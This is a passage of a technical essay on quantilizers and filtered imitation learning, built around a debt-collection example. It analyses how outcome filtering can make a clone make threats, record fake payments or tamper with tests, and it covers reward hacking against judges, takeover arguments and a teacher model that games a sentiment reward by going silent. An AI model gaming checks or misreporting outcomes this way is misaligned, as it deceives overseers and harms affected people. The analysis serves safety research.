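A method that ever takes an action no clerk would take has no guarantee, because the clerks' average harm doesn't limit the harm from actions they never take. Carey points out that this rules out many algorithms that look like sensible compromises. For example, an algorithm that maximizes a weighted sum of score and similarity to humans usually settles on one best action. When actions vary continuously, as with the force of a robot's grip, the demonstrators had zero probability of choosing exactly that action.

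Because only the largest ratio affects the worst case, a scheme that looks gentler can be just as risky. Suppose the company keeps all 10,000 accounts but gives each a training weight that rises evenly with its rank, from 0 for the worst to 2 for the best. This moves the training distribution by only about 0.28 bits of KL divergence, compared with one bit for the filter that keeps the best half. But its largest ratio is also 2, so its worst case is the same. It also favors good accounts less, since the average account it trains on ranks at the 67th percentile, compared with the 75th for the filter.

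Reinforcement learning can do much worse at the same number of bits, even with a penalty for straying from the original model. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) treat the result of such training as a reweighting in which the probability of each output grows exponentially with its score. In their stylized example, a language model nearly always gives a good output, but the score mistakenly rates a few rare bad outputs higher. As training puts more weight on the score, the model's probability concentrates on those bad outputs.

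The branch office's threats fit this model if every other account scores the same. A one-bit reweighting could then raise threats from 0.2% of accounts to about 19%, while a one-bit filter could raise them to at most 0.4%. The filter gives equal weight to every account in the half it keeps, while the reweighting can concentrate extra weight on the two threats. The filter also ignores how far an account scores above the cutoff, so a threat that recovered 10,000 dollars counts the same as a letter that barely made the top half.

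Rare harms are also easy to miss when the company tries to estimate k. If an auditor reads 100 of the 1,000 accounts at random, she has an 81% chance of seeing neither threat and concluding that the clerks do no hidden harm. Dandapanthula and colleagues face a similar problem in choosing which outputs experts should label before a developer trains a model against an automated judge. They propose drawing the outputs from a distribution that covers the models such training might plausibly produce. In their tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's errors, but labels on the original model's typical outputs did not. The company could similarly audit the 100 highest-ranked accounts, which include both threats.

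The 1/q limit applies to good behavior as well as bad. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the model it draws on, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. If a clerk once found a brilliant way to settle a debt, a filter that keeps half the records can at most make such settlements twice as common. The criticism is strongest for tasks that people almost never manage. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the developer has to keep about one record in a million to get a reliable clone, and the bound then allows a hidden harm to become a million times as common. If half the attempts succeed, a developer who keeps only those can get a clone that succeeds almost every time, while at most doubling any harm. A light filter therefore offers a much better tradeoff between reliability and safety on tasks that people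 already do fairly well, such as collecting debts.

### Hidden benefits

The k/q bound assumes that the score misses only harms, but the score also misses benefits, such as the clerks' leniency toward sick debtors. Suppose that clerks were lenient in 30 of the branch office's 1,000 accounts, doing 50 dollars' worth of good each time. Hidden benefits then average 1.50 dollars per account and hidden harms 1 dollar, for a net benefit of 50 cents. In the worst case, a filter that keeps half the accounts drops all 30 lenient ones and keeps both threats. The clone then does 2 dollars of hidden harm per account and no hidden good, whereas applying the k/q formula to the clerks' net benefit would have predicted a benefit of 1 dollar.

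Carey deals with this by extending Taylor's theorem to cases where hidden benefits have a cap, c. The trick is to measure how far each account falls short of the cap. These shortfalls are never negative, so the simple bound applies to them. The clerks' average shortfall is k + c, so the filtered clone's is at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting c again gives a hidden cost of at most:

k/q + c(1 − q)/q

This comes to 2k + c at q = 0.5 and about 1.11k + 0.11c at q = 0.9. For the branch office, k = 0 because the clerks do no net harm, and c = 50 dollars, so at q = 0.5 the formula guarantees a hidden cost of at most 50 dollars per account. The true worst case was 2 dollars. The formula is loose here because it also covers the case where half the accounts each produce 50 dollars of benefit, the other half each produce 50 dollars of harm, and the filter drops exactly the beneficial half.

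The company can get a tighter bound if it knows the harms separately from the benefits. Let g be the clerks' average hidden harm before subtracting any benefits. A filter can raise this to at most g/q and, at worst, remove all the benefits. The clone's net harm is therefore at most g/q, which is 2 dollars in this case, and no cap is necessary. The cap is useful when the company knows only the net harm, because a small net harm may be the difference between an enormous harm and an enormous benefit.

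Carey also considers the reverse case, in which hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not. A filter is never the best choice in this case. Suppose that no way of handling an account can do more than 500 dollars of hidden harm, that the clerks' net hidden cost is still at most 1 dollar, and that the highest-scoring letter recovers 250 dollars. In the worst case, every account that passes the filter does 500 dollars of hidden harm, and the dropped accounts do enough hidden good to keep the clerks' average cost within 1 dollar. The filter that keeps half then guarantees 130 − 500, or −370 dollars. Always sending the highest-scoring letter guarantees −250, and pure imitation guarantees 99.

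If the limit on harm were 20 dollars, the guarantees would be 110 for the filter, 230 for the single letter and 99 for imitation, so the filter would have a higher guarantee than imitation but a lower one than the single letter. A filter that drops some behavior entirely has the same worst-case harm as the optimizer and recovers less money, so either imitation or the optimizer always has a higher guarantee.

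### When the stakes have no limit in either direction

Carey proves that if neither harms nor benefits have a limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. The proof needs just one action that the strategy takes more often than the demonstrators do and one that it takes less often. Suppose the clerks begin half of their accounts with a phone call and half with a letter, while the model calls in 51% and writes in 49%. If each call has a hidden value of −M and each letter +M, the clerks' average is zero, so by the company's standard they do no net harm. The model's average is 0.49M − 0.51M, or −0.02M. Because M can be arbitrarily large, so can the expected loss.

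A very light filter is enough to cause this. If the company drops 2% of its accounts and all of them happen to start with a letter, the split becomes 51 to 49.

But a clone of all the records fails the same test. If a network learns from 2,500 of these clerks' accounts, the split in its training data will be off by at least a percentage point about a third of the time by chance, and the network will add its own errors. Hiring a new clerk who liked the phone would also cause a mismatch. No real clone matches its demonstrators exactly, so the theorem gives the company no reason to prefer training on all the records.

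A filter's errors still differ in direction from chance errors, and this counts against the filter. For any model that does only what the clerks do, the change in average hidden value exactly equals the covariance, across the clerks' accounts, between the density ratio and the hidden value. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. With chance errors, the covariance is as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected change is zero.

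With a filter on money recovered, the covariance is negative if lucrative methods tend to do hidden harm, and when the stakes are huge, even a small negative covariance causes a large loss. Whether lucrative methods do tend to be harmful depends on how debt collection works, but Carey's theorem applies either way because it covers the worst case.

Covariance also gives a bound that doesn't need a cap. Let σ be the standard deviation of the hidden value across the clerks' accounts. A filter can lower the average hidden value by at most σ√((1 − q)/q). This limit is σ when the filter keeps half and about a tenth of σ when it keeps 99%. It doesn't contradict Carey's theorem, which puts no limit on how widely the hidden values vary. For the threats alone, σ is about 22 dollars, so k/q is a far better bound. But if the score misses both harms and benefits, a company may find it easier to say how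 much they vary than to name the largest possible benefit.

### When a limit on hidden benefits is realistic

A letter about a 200-dollar debt can do only a limited amount of good that goes unrecorded, and a robot arm lifting a cube can do even less. A modest cap is reasonable for tasks like these, where a mistake affects one debtor or one cube.

Assuming that stakes are limited is much less reasonable for a system that runs a research program or advises a government. One decision in a thousand might do more good than all the others together, yet rank near the bottom on a score such as papers published per year. The decisions could also have good or bad effects decades later that nobody can foresee. For broad, autonomous work of this kind, some researchers think it is better to assume that stakes have no limit in either direction. Under that assumption, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

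MIRI's announcement also notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the distribution they start from, and that they behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

So the bound is most useful for a limited task where doing slightly better than humans is good enough. The people who choose the score also have to trust that the demonstrations include whatever the score leaves out, such as the clerks' general avoidance of threats, and that the filter won't remove the clerks' rare acts of great value.

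### Doubling a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose the clerks' way of working carries a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden catastrophe per account. A filter that keeps half could raise this to two in a million. Over 100,000 accounts, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 9.5% to 18%. The same increase would come from giving a pure clone 200,000 accounts. Someone who would refuse the filter for this reason alone should therefore also refuse to let the pure clone do twice as much work.

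Doubling the probability of something makes no difference if the clerks would never do it, and by Cohen and Hutter's argument a takeover is one of those things. The company's logs alone couldn't establish this, because finding no disasters in 1,000 accounts would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The evidence that clerks would never take over comes from all of human history and from the limits on what clerks can do.

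The doubling also applies only to harms that add up one account at a time. Suppose one threat does little damage but three on the same day cause a riot, and the clone handles 100 accounts a day. If 0.2% of accounts involve a threat, the chance of a riot on a given day is about 0.11%. If the filter doubles the rate of threats to 0.4%, the chance rises to about 0.78%, roughly seven times as high. To apply k/q here, the company would have to treat a whole day's work as one demonstration. If it still filtered account by account, the retained share for the day would be far smaller than one half.

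The same thing happens inside an account if the company scores individual letters. Suppose it keeps the better half of the letters sent in each situation, and an account takes ten letters. Each letter can become at most twice as likely, but a particular sequence of ten letters can become up to 1,024 times as likely. If the company instead keeps the better half of whole accounts, the sequence can become at most twice as likely, provided that the clone reproduces whole accounts at the rates found in the kept records.

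## Chance events and the policy trained on filtered records

The 1/q limit holds for the records that pass a filter. It holds for the clone only if the clone produces whole episodes at the rates found in those records. A clone can copy every clerk's decisions perfectly and still fail to do this, because episodes also depend on debtors, the economy and luck. A filter can make lucky events more common in the records without making them more common in the clone's work.

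### What a filter does to each decision

Suppose that the clone fits the kept records exactly and that, at each decision, it sees everything the clerk saw up to that point, which is the history. Bayes' rule then gives the clone's probability for any action. It is the clerks' probability multiplied by

P(kept | history, action) / P(kept | history)

This is the density ratio again, computed only among records that share a history. The numerator is the fraction that pass the filter among those records with the given action, and the denominator is the fraction that pass among all of them.

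Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same multiplier for a close relative of filtered cloning. Their policies learn to predict an action from the situation and the total reward that followed, and the user then asks for a high reward. The argument from here to the end of the bad-month example is original and uses only elementary probability, but nobody has reviewed it.

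When an episode contains several decisions, their multipliers multiply together. In an example without chance events, the clerk's actions alone determine whether an account passes. Clerks first send a polite letter on 80% of accounts, then phone 60% of those. They first send a stern letter on the other 20%, then make an illegal threat in 10% of those. Every account with a call or a threat passes, and the rest fail. The filter keeps the 48% of accounts with a call and the 2% with a threat, or half of all accounts.

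Only 10% of accounts with a stern opening pass, against 50% overall, so the clone's multiplier for a stern opening is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. It opens sternly in 4% of accounts. After a stern opening, every kept record contains a threat, so the multiplier for a threat is 1/0.1, or 10, and the clone always threatens. It therefore makes threats in 4% of accounts, exactly twice the clerks' rate. The rate only doubles, despite the tenfold multiplier, because the clone opens sternly a fifth as often as the clerks do.

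In the product (0.1/0.5) × (1/0.1), the 0.1 cancels and leaves 1/0.5. The same happens in longer episodes without chance events. Each action leads to exactly one next situation, so the share of records that pass the filter after the action equals the share that pass in the next situation. The product therefore telescopes, meaning each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only P(kept | whole episode)/q remains, which is at most 1/q.

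A chance event spoils the cancellation. Several situations might follow the action, and the share that passes in the one that does follow may be far lower than the share that passed a moment earlier. Each chance event before a decision leaves behind the factor

P(kept | just before the event) / P(kept | just after it)

After good luck the factor is below 1. After bad luck it is above 1, and it has no upper limit. (A chance event after the last decision is harmless to the bound, because no later multiplier depends on it.)

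### The bad month

Suppose the company now gives its clerks a monthly target and treats each clerk's month as one demonstration. Half of all months are good, and in those every clerk hits the target honestly. In bad months, 1% of clerks hit the target by recording fake payments, and the rest miss it. The company keeps only the demonstrations that hit the target.

Out of 10,000 months, 5,000 are good and 5,000 are bad, and clerks falsify the books in 50 of the bad ones. The filter keeps the good months and the falsified ones, which make up 50.5% of the total, so it applies slightly less than one bit of selection. Falsified months are 0.5% of all months and 0.99% of the kept ones. Their density ratio is therefore 1.98, or 1/0.505, the maximum for a filter that keeps 50.5% of months.

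But the books are falsified in every bad month among the kept records, so a clone that can recognize a bad month will falsify the books in all of them. Once the clone starts work, half its months are bad, so it falsifies in 50% of months. That is 100 times the clerks' rate, against a limit of about 2 times (1.98). The gap arises because bad months are 50.5 times as common on the job as in the kept records (0.505/0.01), and 50.5 × 1.98 is 100.

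A true quantilizer with q = 0.5 does much better. It ranks the clerks' whole ways of working by expected score and picks one at random from the top half. Suppose that the same 1% of clerks falsify in every bad month. They hit the target every month, while honest clerks hit it half the time on average. The top half then contains the falsifiers, who are 1% of all clerks, and honest clerks, who are another 49%, so the quantilizer picks a falsifier 2% of the time and falsifies in 1% of months. (If every clerk instead falsified in 1% of bad months, all clerks would have the same expected score, and the rate would stay at 0.5%.) The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't apply to the company's filter, because the company ranked months rather than ways of working, and a month's rank depends mostly on luck.

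A lighter filter doesn't fix this. The table changes how common bad months are and leaves everything else as it was.

| Share of months that are bad | Retained share q | Bits of selection | Clerks falsify | Kept records falsified (the 1/q limit) | Clone falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.901 | 0.15 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.014 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |

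In every row the clone falsifies 100 times as often as the clerks, because the ratio depends only on how rarely the clerks falsified in a bad month. If one clerk in 10,000 did it, the ratio would be 10,000.

The absolute rate does fall as the filter gets lighter, which gives a weaker guarantee that is also original. The filter drops a share 1 − q of the records, so it can change how often a chance event appears by at most 1 − q, averaged over the kept records. An exact clone's rate for any behavior is therefore at most the rate in the kept records plus 1 − q for each chance event in the episode. In the last row of the table, this limit is about 1%, and the clone reaches it. A limit of one percentage point gives some protection against an ordinary nuisance, but almost none against a harm that clerks cause once in a million accounts. With ten chance events and q = 0.9, the formula allows any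 rate up to 100%.

The company would have trouble noticing any of this from its scores, because the clone hits the target every month, whereas the clerks hit it in 50.5% of months.

Good and bad months can stand for anything the clone can see but can't choose, such as the difficulty of a coding agent's problem. If a developer keeps only the runs that pass the tests, and runs on a nearly impossible problem pass only by tampering with the tests, then every kept run on such a problem involves tampering. Even if very few of the kept runs overall involve tampering, a model trained on them may tamper whenever the problem is hard enough.

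### How far the example depends on its assumptions

If the clone can't recognize a bad month before it acts, it can't tell the 50 falsified months from the 5,000 honest ones. It then falsifies in 0.99% of months, good and bad alike, and the limit holds. A better-informed clone does more harm here. Suppose it sees a sales forecast that identifies the kind of month correctly 90% of the time. About 8% of the kept months with a bad forecast are falsified, so the clone falsifies at that rate when the forecast is bad. Overall, it falsifies in about 4.2% of months, more than eight times the clerks' rate.

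The clone's falsification rate reaches 50% only if it also fits the records exactly. A real network would have 50 examples of bad months and 5,000 of good ones, and it might carry its honest behavior over from good months to bad ones. Its rate would then fall between about 1% and 50%. Training does push toward the higher figure, because a model has to use the kind of month to predict which kept months contain falsified books. More data wouldn't help either, because with 100 times as many months the clone would have 5,000 examples of falsifying in a bad month and still none of honesty in one.

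This result comes from the filter, which cut the share of bad months from 50% in the world to 1% in the records, so the clone's records don't match the conditions it works in. *Physical AI* sorts the familiar problems of behavioral cloning into fitting errors, averaging, and distribution shift caused by the policy itself. None of these explains the result, because the clone in the example fits its records perfectly, averages nothing, and has no influence over which months are bad.

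### Published work on copied luck

Several reinforcement learning papers describe how a policy trained on successes copies choices that succeeded by luck. Most consider chance events that come after a decision, where filtering makes gambles look better than they are. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions, which the demonstrator picks equally often. One action always pays 1. Another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A policy cloned from those episodes earns an average of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, while always taking the safe action earns 1. By these figures, selecting the episodes that earned 1 keeps half of all episodes, so one bit of selection is enough to produce the error.

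Brandfonbrener and colleagues have a starker case with two actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. For example, the safe action might always give a reward of 0.99, while the gamble gives 1 once in a hundred times and otherwise 0. Keeping only the episodes with a reward of 1 leaves only gambles, so the clone gambles every time and averages 0.01. This filter is heavy, keeping one episode in 200, but it stays within the 1/q limit because the share of gambles only doubles, from half of the episodes to all of them.

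Copied luck can cause two separate problems. Chance after a decision can make the clone worse at its task, but the density ratio stays within 1/q if nothing random happened before it. Chance before a decision can push the density ratio far beyond 1/q while the clone's score looks perfect. The second problem matters more for safety, but the papers cover it less because they focus on lost reward.

The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues does include the relevant quantity, though. They prove that asking for a given reward works well if the world is nearly free of chance after the starting situation and if the demonstrators got that reward with at least some probability α in every starting situation. When they extend the analysis to cloning the top share of episodes, α becomes the smallest share of records above the cut-off in any situation. In the example of the months, that share is 50.5%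 overall, but it is 100% in good months and 1% in bad ones. α is therefore 0.01, which the company cannot see from its figure for q, and 1/α is the hundredfold increase in falsification. Their bound on lost reward is zero in this case, because nothing random happens after the month begins, and the clone does lose no reward.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, describe the same reweighting of the demonstrators' actions in terms of Q-values, the expected reward after taking an action in a situation. They prove that, for a single task, the reweighted policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators did. It can earn less when the records mix several tasks, because the method pools everyone's actions in a situation, regardless of task, before reweighting them. In a small example with two tasks, this made the policies about 13%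 worse than those that produced the data, and they show that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse each time. They expect such losses to be more likely when starting situations vary widely and when the world responds to actions partly by chance. A company whose clerks all chase the same target has one task, so their proof predicts the higher score but has no bearing on the falsified books.

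Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces copied luck to conditioning on success. He reviews an approach that treats decision-making as inferring which actions an agent probably took, given that every step of an episode went well. If the world contains chance, this condition changes the probabilities of starting situations and of the world's responses, as well as those of the actions. The resulting policy acts as if it had some control over chance events. In the same way, the company's kept records would be ordinary records in a world where clerks could almost always arrange to have a good month.

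Levine's formula shows how this favors risk. It values an uncertain prospect at the logarithm of the average of exp(V), rather than the average of V, where V is the value of each possible outcome. Suppose a safe action has value −1 and a gamble leads with equal chances to 0 or −20. The gamble's average value is −10, but the formula values it at about −0.69, which is better than the safe action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

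Levine presents a fix that holds the starting situation and the world's responses at their true probabilities and lets only the policy adjust. The gamble then gets its correct value of −10. This fix would not help the company, because once a bad month has begun, falsifying the books is the only behavior that hits the target, and a method that used the true probabilities would still choose it.

Paster and colleagues propose a different fix, ESPER. A neural network sorts episodes into groups so that an episode's group doesn't help predict its chance events. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average result, and the policy learns which actions go with each average. They tested it on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, won by making a 128 tile. ESPER won about 80% of games, while a policy trained on individual results won about 60% at best and didn't improve when its training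 data increased from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames. They also tested Connect Four, with an opponent who neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time and records that included a player who always played there. ESPER won nearly every game. The policy trained on individual results did worse, but the paper gives its best average result as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, where 1 is a win.

ESPER removes luck from the ranking but doesn't limit how selective a developer can be. If the grouping worked ideally on the company's records, the clerks who always falsify in bad months would form the group with the highest average result, and a policy asked for that average would falsify in every bad month. To get the quantilizer's protection, the company would have to rank by average result and also keep a large share of the records.

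### Keeping a share within each situation

The company could instead filter good and bad months separately, keeping the best half of each. All good months hit the target, so it would pick half of them at random. Among bad months, it would keep the 1% with falsified books and fill the rest of that half with honest months that missed the target. The clone would then falsify in 2% of bad months, or 1% of all months, as the quantilizer does.

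This works because the multiplier's denominator, P(kept | history), is now q in every situation, so no decision can become more than 1/q times as likely, whatever chance events came before it. The drawback is that the company must train on failures. A developer of coding agents using this rule would have to keep some unsuccessful runs on every impossible problem, so that the model had honest examples of not solving it.

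The protection depends on the filter distinguishing situations as finely as the clone does. Suppose half of the bad months are severe, and honest clerks recover less in a severe month than in a mild one. If the company ranks all bad months together by the sum on the books and keeps the top half, it keeps the falsified months and honest mild ones. Every severe month in the kept records is falsified, so the clone falsifies in all severe months, which are 25% of all months. In text, situations rarely repeat exactly, so a developer has to decide which ones are alike, and the network may pick up on differences that the developer ignored.

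The limit is also weaker for longer tasks. The factors multiply, as with the ten letters to one debtor, so the limit for an episode of T decisions is (1/q)^T. To hold that limit at 2, the company would have to keep about 93% of the records in each situation for ten decisions and about 99.3% for a hundred. With such light filtering, the clone would perform much like the clerks, which fits MIRI's warning about repeated games.

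The factor (1/q)^T is a worst case. If the damage from falsified months adds up and the clone's actions don't affect which months are bad, filtering within each kind of month at most doubles the total. A harm that needs several bad acts, like the riot, can more than double. If the fraud succeeds only when the same clerk falsifies in three bad months in a row, filtering makes it eight times as likely in any three bad months. If one action also leads to situations where the next bad action is easier, the factors can accumulate over the whole episode.

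Filtering whole episodes can raise the probability of any sequence, good or bad, by at most a factor of 1/q. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that, to match the best possible policy, cloning the top share of episodes may require keeping a share that shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. Filtering by situation is attractive because it avoids this by letting the increases multiply across decisions, but it can raise the probability of ten harmful decisions in a row in the same way.

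A simpler option is to rank clerks over a longer period. Suppose that the same 1% of clerks always falsify in bad months, and that the company keeps the half of its clerks who hit the most targets in a year, breaking ties at random. It keeps the records of all their months, good and bad. An honest clerk still needs some luck to make the top half, but the kept clerks have plenty of honest bad months on file. A clone that sees only the current month would falsify in about 1.3% of months, which is 2.6 times the clerks' rate. Over more years, luck would even out and the figure would approach the quantilizer's 1%. The method requires long records for each clerk, so the company can't use it if it has only unsigned accounts.

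Some researchers have extended quantilizers more directly to tasks with many steps. They assume that hidden harm depends on the situations an agent visits and adds up over time. For each policy, they calculate how many times more often it visits each situation than a trusted human policy does, and take the largest of these ratios. They look for the policy that best balances a high reward with a low maximum ratio. In the example, limiting this ratio to 2 would hold falsified months to 1%, because a month with falsified books is itself a situation. An algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but it requires the probability of every situation that might follow each action. The company could estimate these probabilities for a two-state world of good and bad months, but hardly for letters to debtors.

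## What a model infers from filtered examples

The calculations so far assume that the clone reproduces the kept records exactly. But many rules fit the same letters and disagree about debtors unlike any in the files. The rule a network learns depends partly on the inductive bias of its training method, which is the method's tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit equally well. Much of the argument about imitation concerns a bias toward simple rules.

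### A simpler rule than the human one

A clerk writing a letter has a result in mind and plans a step or two ahead. In *imitation learning considered unsafe*, Krueger argued that a flexible network with a bias toward simple solutions, trained to copy such decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, including the planning. It probably wouldn't learn the exact process. In his example, the person plans over a limited period, or stops caring beyond some level of success, and the network learns the planning without the limit.

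"Recover the money" is a shorter rule than "recover the money as a clerk would, by the end of the quarter, and only while it seems worth the trouble". Krueger feared that a planner without such limits would have instrumental goals and be dangerous. But he also thought that the errors might be fairly harmless, that the approximation might be good enough, and that developers might be able to restrict the network to rules that don't plan in this way.

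Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in four steps:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will find that the simplest description of some human actions is that they accomplish X optimally.
3. In similar situations, it will then act optimally and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves gaining control over humanity, to make sure of X.

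They reject steps 2 and 3. They argue that step 3 fails because a network has to fit all its training data, most of which is plainly human. A rule that copies people in most situations and plans optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than a rule that always copies people. They argue that step 2 fails because nobody has ever planned optimally in the sense that step 4 requires. People agonize for hours over the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds, and a capable learner could easily tell the difference. They think the argument they are criticizing seems persuasive because "competence" means sensible human effort in one step and unlimited planning in another.

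They also consider a vaguer worry, that the human rule and the unlimited rule differ by such a small edit that training might produce the wrong one. They answer that training scores a rule by how well it explains the data, so an advanced learner would make the edit.

Defenders of the argument reply that neural networks often seem to learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on planning, so there could be a dangerous period in between. More training should end that period if the records contain examples that teach the limits, but a filter can remove those examples.

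### How close a filter comes to a record of optimal actions

Cohen and Hutter concede that part of their reply fails if every action in the dataset is optimally planned, because no ordinary human behavior would contradict the simpler rule. They doubt that anyone could assemble such a dataset, since people generally can't recognize which actions are optimal. Filtering by outcome doesn't require that ability, only knowledge of how each account ended, and it moves the dataset part of the way toward one in which every action is optimally planned.

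Suppose the clerks recovered some money on 9,500 of the 10,000 accounts. On the other 500, the debtor had died or gone bankrupt, and the clerk wrote off the debt and reported it. The company drops those 500. The retained share is 0.95, so the filter applies about 0.07 bits of selection, and no behavior becomes more than about 1.05 times as common. But the records now contain no example of a clerk failing or honestly giving up. If the company had dropped 500 accounts at random instead, about 475 of the write-offs would have remained.

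The effect on inference is much larger than 0.07 bits suggests, because the evidence adds up across accounts. In the full records, a single write-off refutes the rule "collection always succeeds". In the kept records, each account is 1/0.95 times as likely under that rule as under the rule "collection succeeds 95% of the time". Over 9,500 accounts, those factors multiply to about 2⁷⁰³, which is 703 bits of evidence that collection always succeeds.

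That evidence concerns only the results. The 9,500 letters still include some that are late, badly spelled or missing the offer of instalments, and an optimal planner would write none of these. "Do what clerks do on accounts that end in payment" explains the results as well as "always get paid" does, and explains the letters much better. Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore still holds for nearly everything the clone does with ordinary debtors.

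Training on the kept records gives much less reassurance about a debtor who can't pay, because none of those records covers that case. A clone might go on sending ordinary letters until somebody stops it. It might press the debtor harder and harder. Or, since every kept account ends with a payment in the books, it might enter a payment that nobody made. All three behaviors are consistent with every record the clone saw, so its inductive bias determines which one it picks for the 5% of accounts where the debtor can't pay.

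The number of bits of selection is a poor guide to this danger. Dropping half of all the accounts by coin toss applies a full bit of selection but leaves about 250 write-offs, which is plenty to learn from. Keeping a small share of the failures, as in the last section, also fixes the problem here. If the company puts back 50 of the 500 write-offs, only about 0.5% of its training accounts are failures, but in every hopeless account in the records, the clerk now reports the truth.

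### The character behind the examples

The company would probably start from a language model already trained on a lot of text about clerks, debts and lies. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. Because these stay the same, inferring them helps predict the speaker's text, so several researchers have suggested that models learn to simulate personas while learning to predict text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the persona selection model, in which later training selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and the language model moves toward the persona that best explains the examples.

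If this is right, it supports Cohen and Hutter's argument. The persona that best explains several thousand slightly careless letters is a human clerk, and the model's idea of a clerk includes an ordinary reluctance to ruin people. But a clerk who has never reported a failure could be very skilled, lucky in her accounts, or in the habit of hiding failures. The kept letters may not show which, in which case the model's inference depends on its earlier training data. A human reader who knew about the filter would draw no conclusion from the missing failures, but the model doesn't know about it unless the company supplies that information.

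These inferences can go beyond what the examples directly show. *Story Imprinting* reports that when models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about it. In another experiment, training on answers that contained no cheating still raised the rate of cheating. The persona account doesn't predict how a light filter will change a given model, because that depends on which characters the model already associates with constant success.

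### Close to the model, far from the people

A clone also differs from its demonstrators in ways that filtering didn't cause, and selection can act on those differences. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers start with a base model that predicts human text, train it further for reward, and penalize or limit its KL divergence from the base model. They hope that the base model is close to people and that limiting the divergence will therefore keep the trained model close to people too.

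The last step of that reasoning is invalid. KL divergence is asymmetric, and imitation training makes it small in only one direction. This ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do, but does much less to stop it from giving a little probability to things people never do.

The proof uses a coin that never lands heads under the trusted policy. Under the imitator, it lands heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any small positive number, and the selected policy is identical to the imitator. The divergence of the trusted policy from the imitator is less than ε, and the divergence of the selected policy from the imitator is zero. But the divergence of the selected policy from the trusted policy is infinite, because the selected policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does. With ε = 0.01, the divergence is infinite even though the selected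 policy produces heads on average only once in 200 tosses.

One bad toss in 200 may not matter much by itself. Their main theorem concerns how far an optimizer could amplify such errors. It applies to an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator. The imitator gives each model a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, then shifts weight toward the models that predict the demonstrator best.

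The theorem states that once an unprecedented event that a short program can describe has occurred, there is a policy that from then on comes as close as one likes to the highest achievable reward while keeping a small total KL divergence from the imitator. Regardless of how decent the demonstrators were, that divergence is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, plus the bits needed to describe the reward, plus a constant and a term that depends on the target value and the history so far.

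The proof pairs each model of the demonstrator with a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. Records made before the event don't change this ratio, because both models predict them identically. When the event occurs, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight predicts that the demonstrator will start maximizing reward. With Δ = 20, that minimum is about one in a million, whether the imitator learned from a thousand records or a billion.

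More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is weaker evidence against light filtering than against reinforcement learning. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, and the proof shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. Light filtering of the imitator's samples would leave a one-in-a-million behavior very rare. Making that behavior routine would take about 20 bits of selection, which could come from ordinary reinforcement learning or from 20 rounds of a one-bit filter.

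Readers of an online summary by Cohen and colleagues disagreed about whether new situations are a special problem for imitation. One argued that a system that can work out what would earn reward in a strange situation can probably also work out what normal behavior would be there. Another replied that reward covers more cases than behavior does, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This second point seems right, and it is also why filtering by outcome is attractive, since the company can score an account without understanding how the clerk got the money.

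### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher, which started as the same model. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as reward. A conversation lasted 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

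The teacher had a fixed budget of KL divergence from Mixtral for the whole conversation, and the network was designed to stay within it. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but one of the four was discarded because it had learned too little.

The teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then took almost none of it. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence, but it used nearly all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

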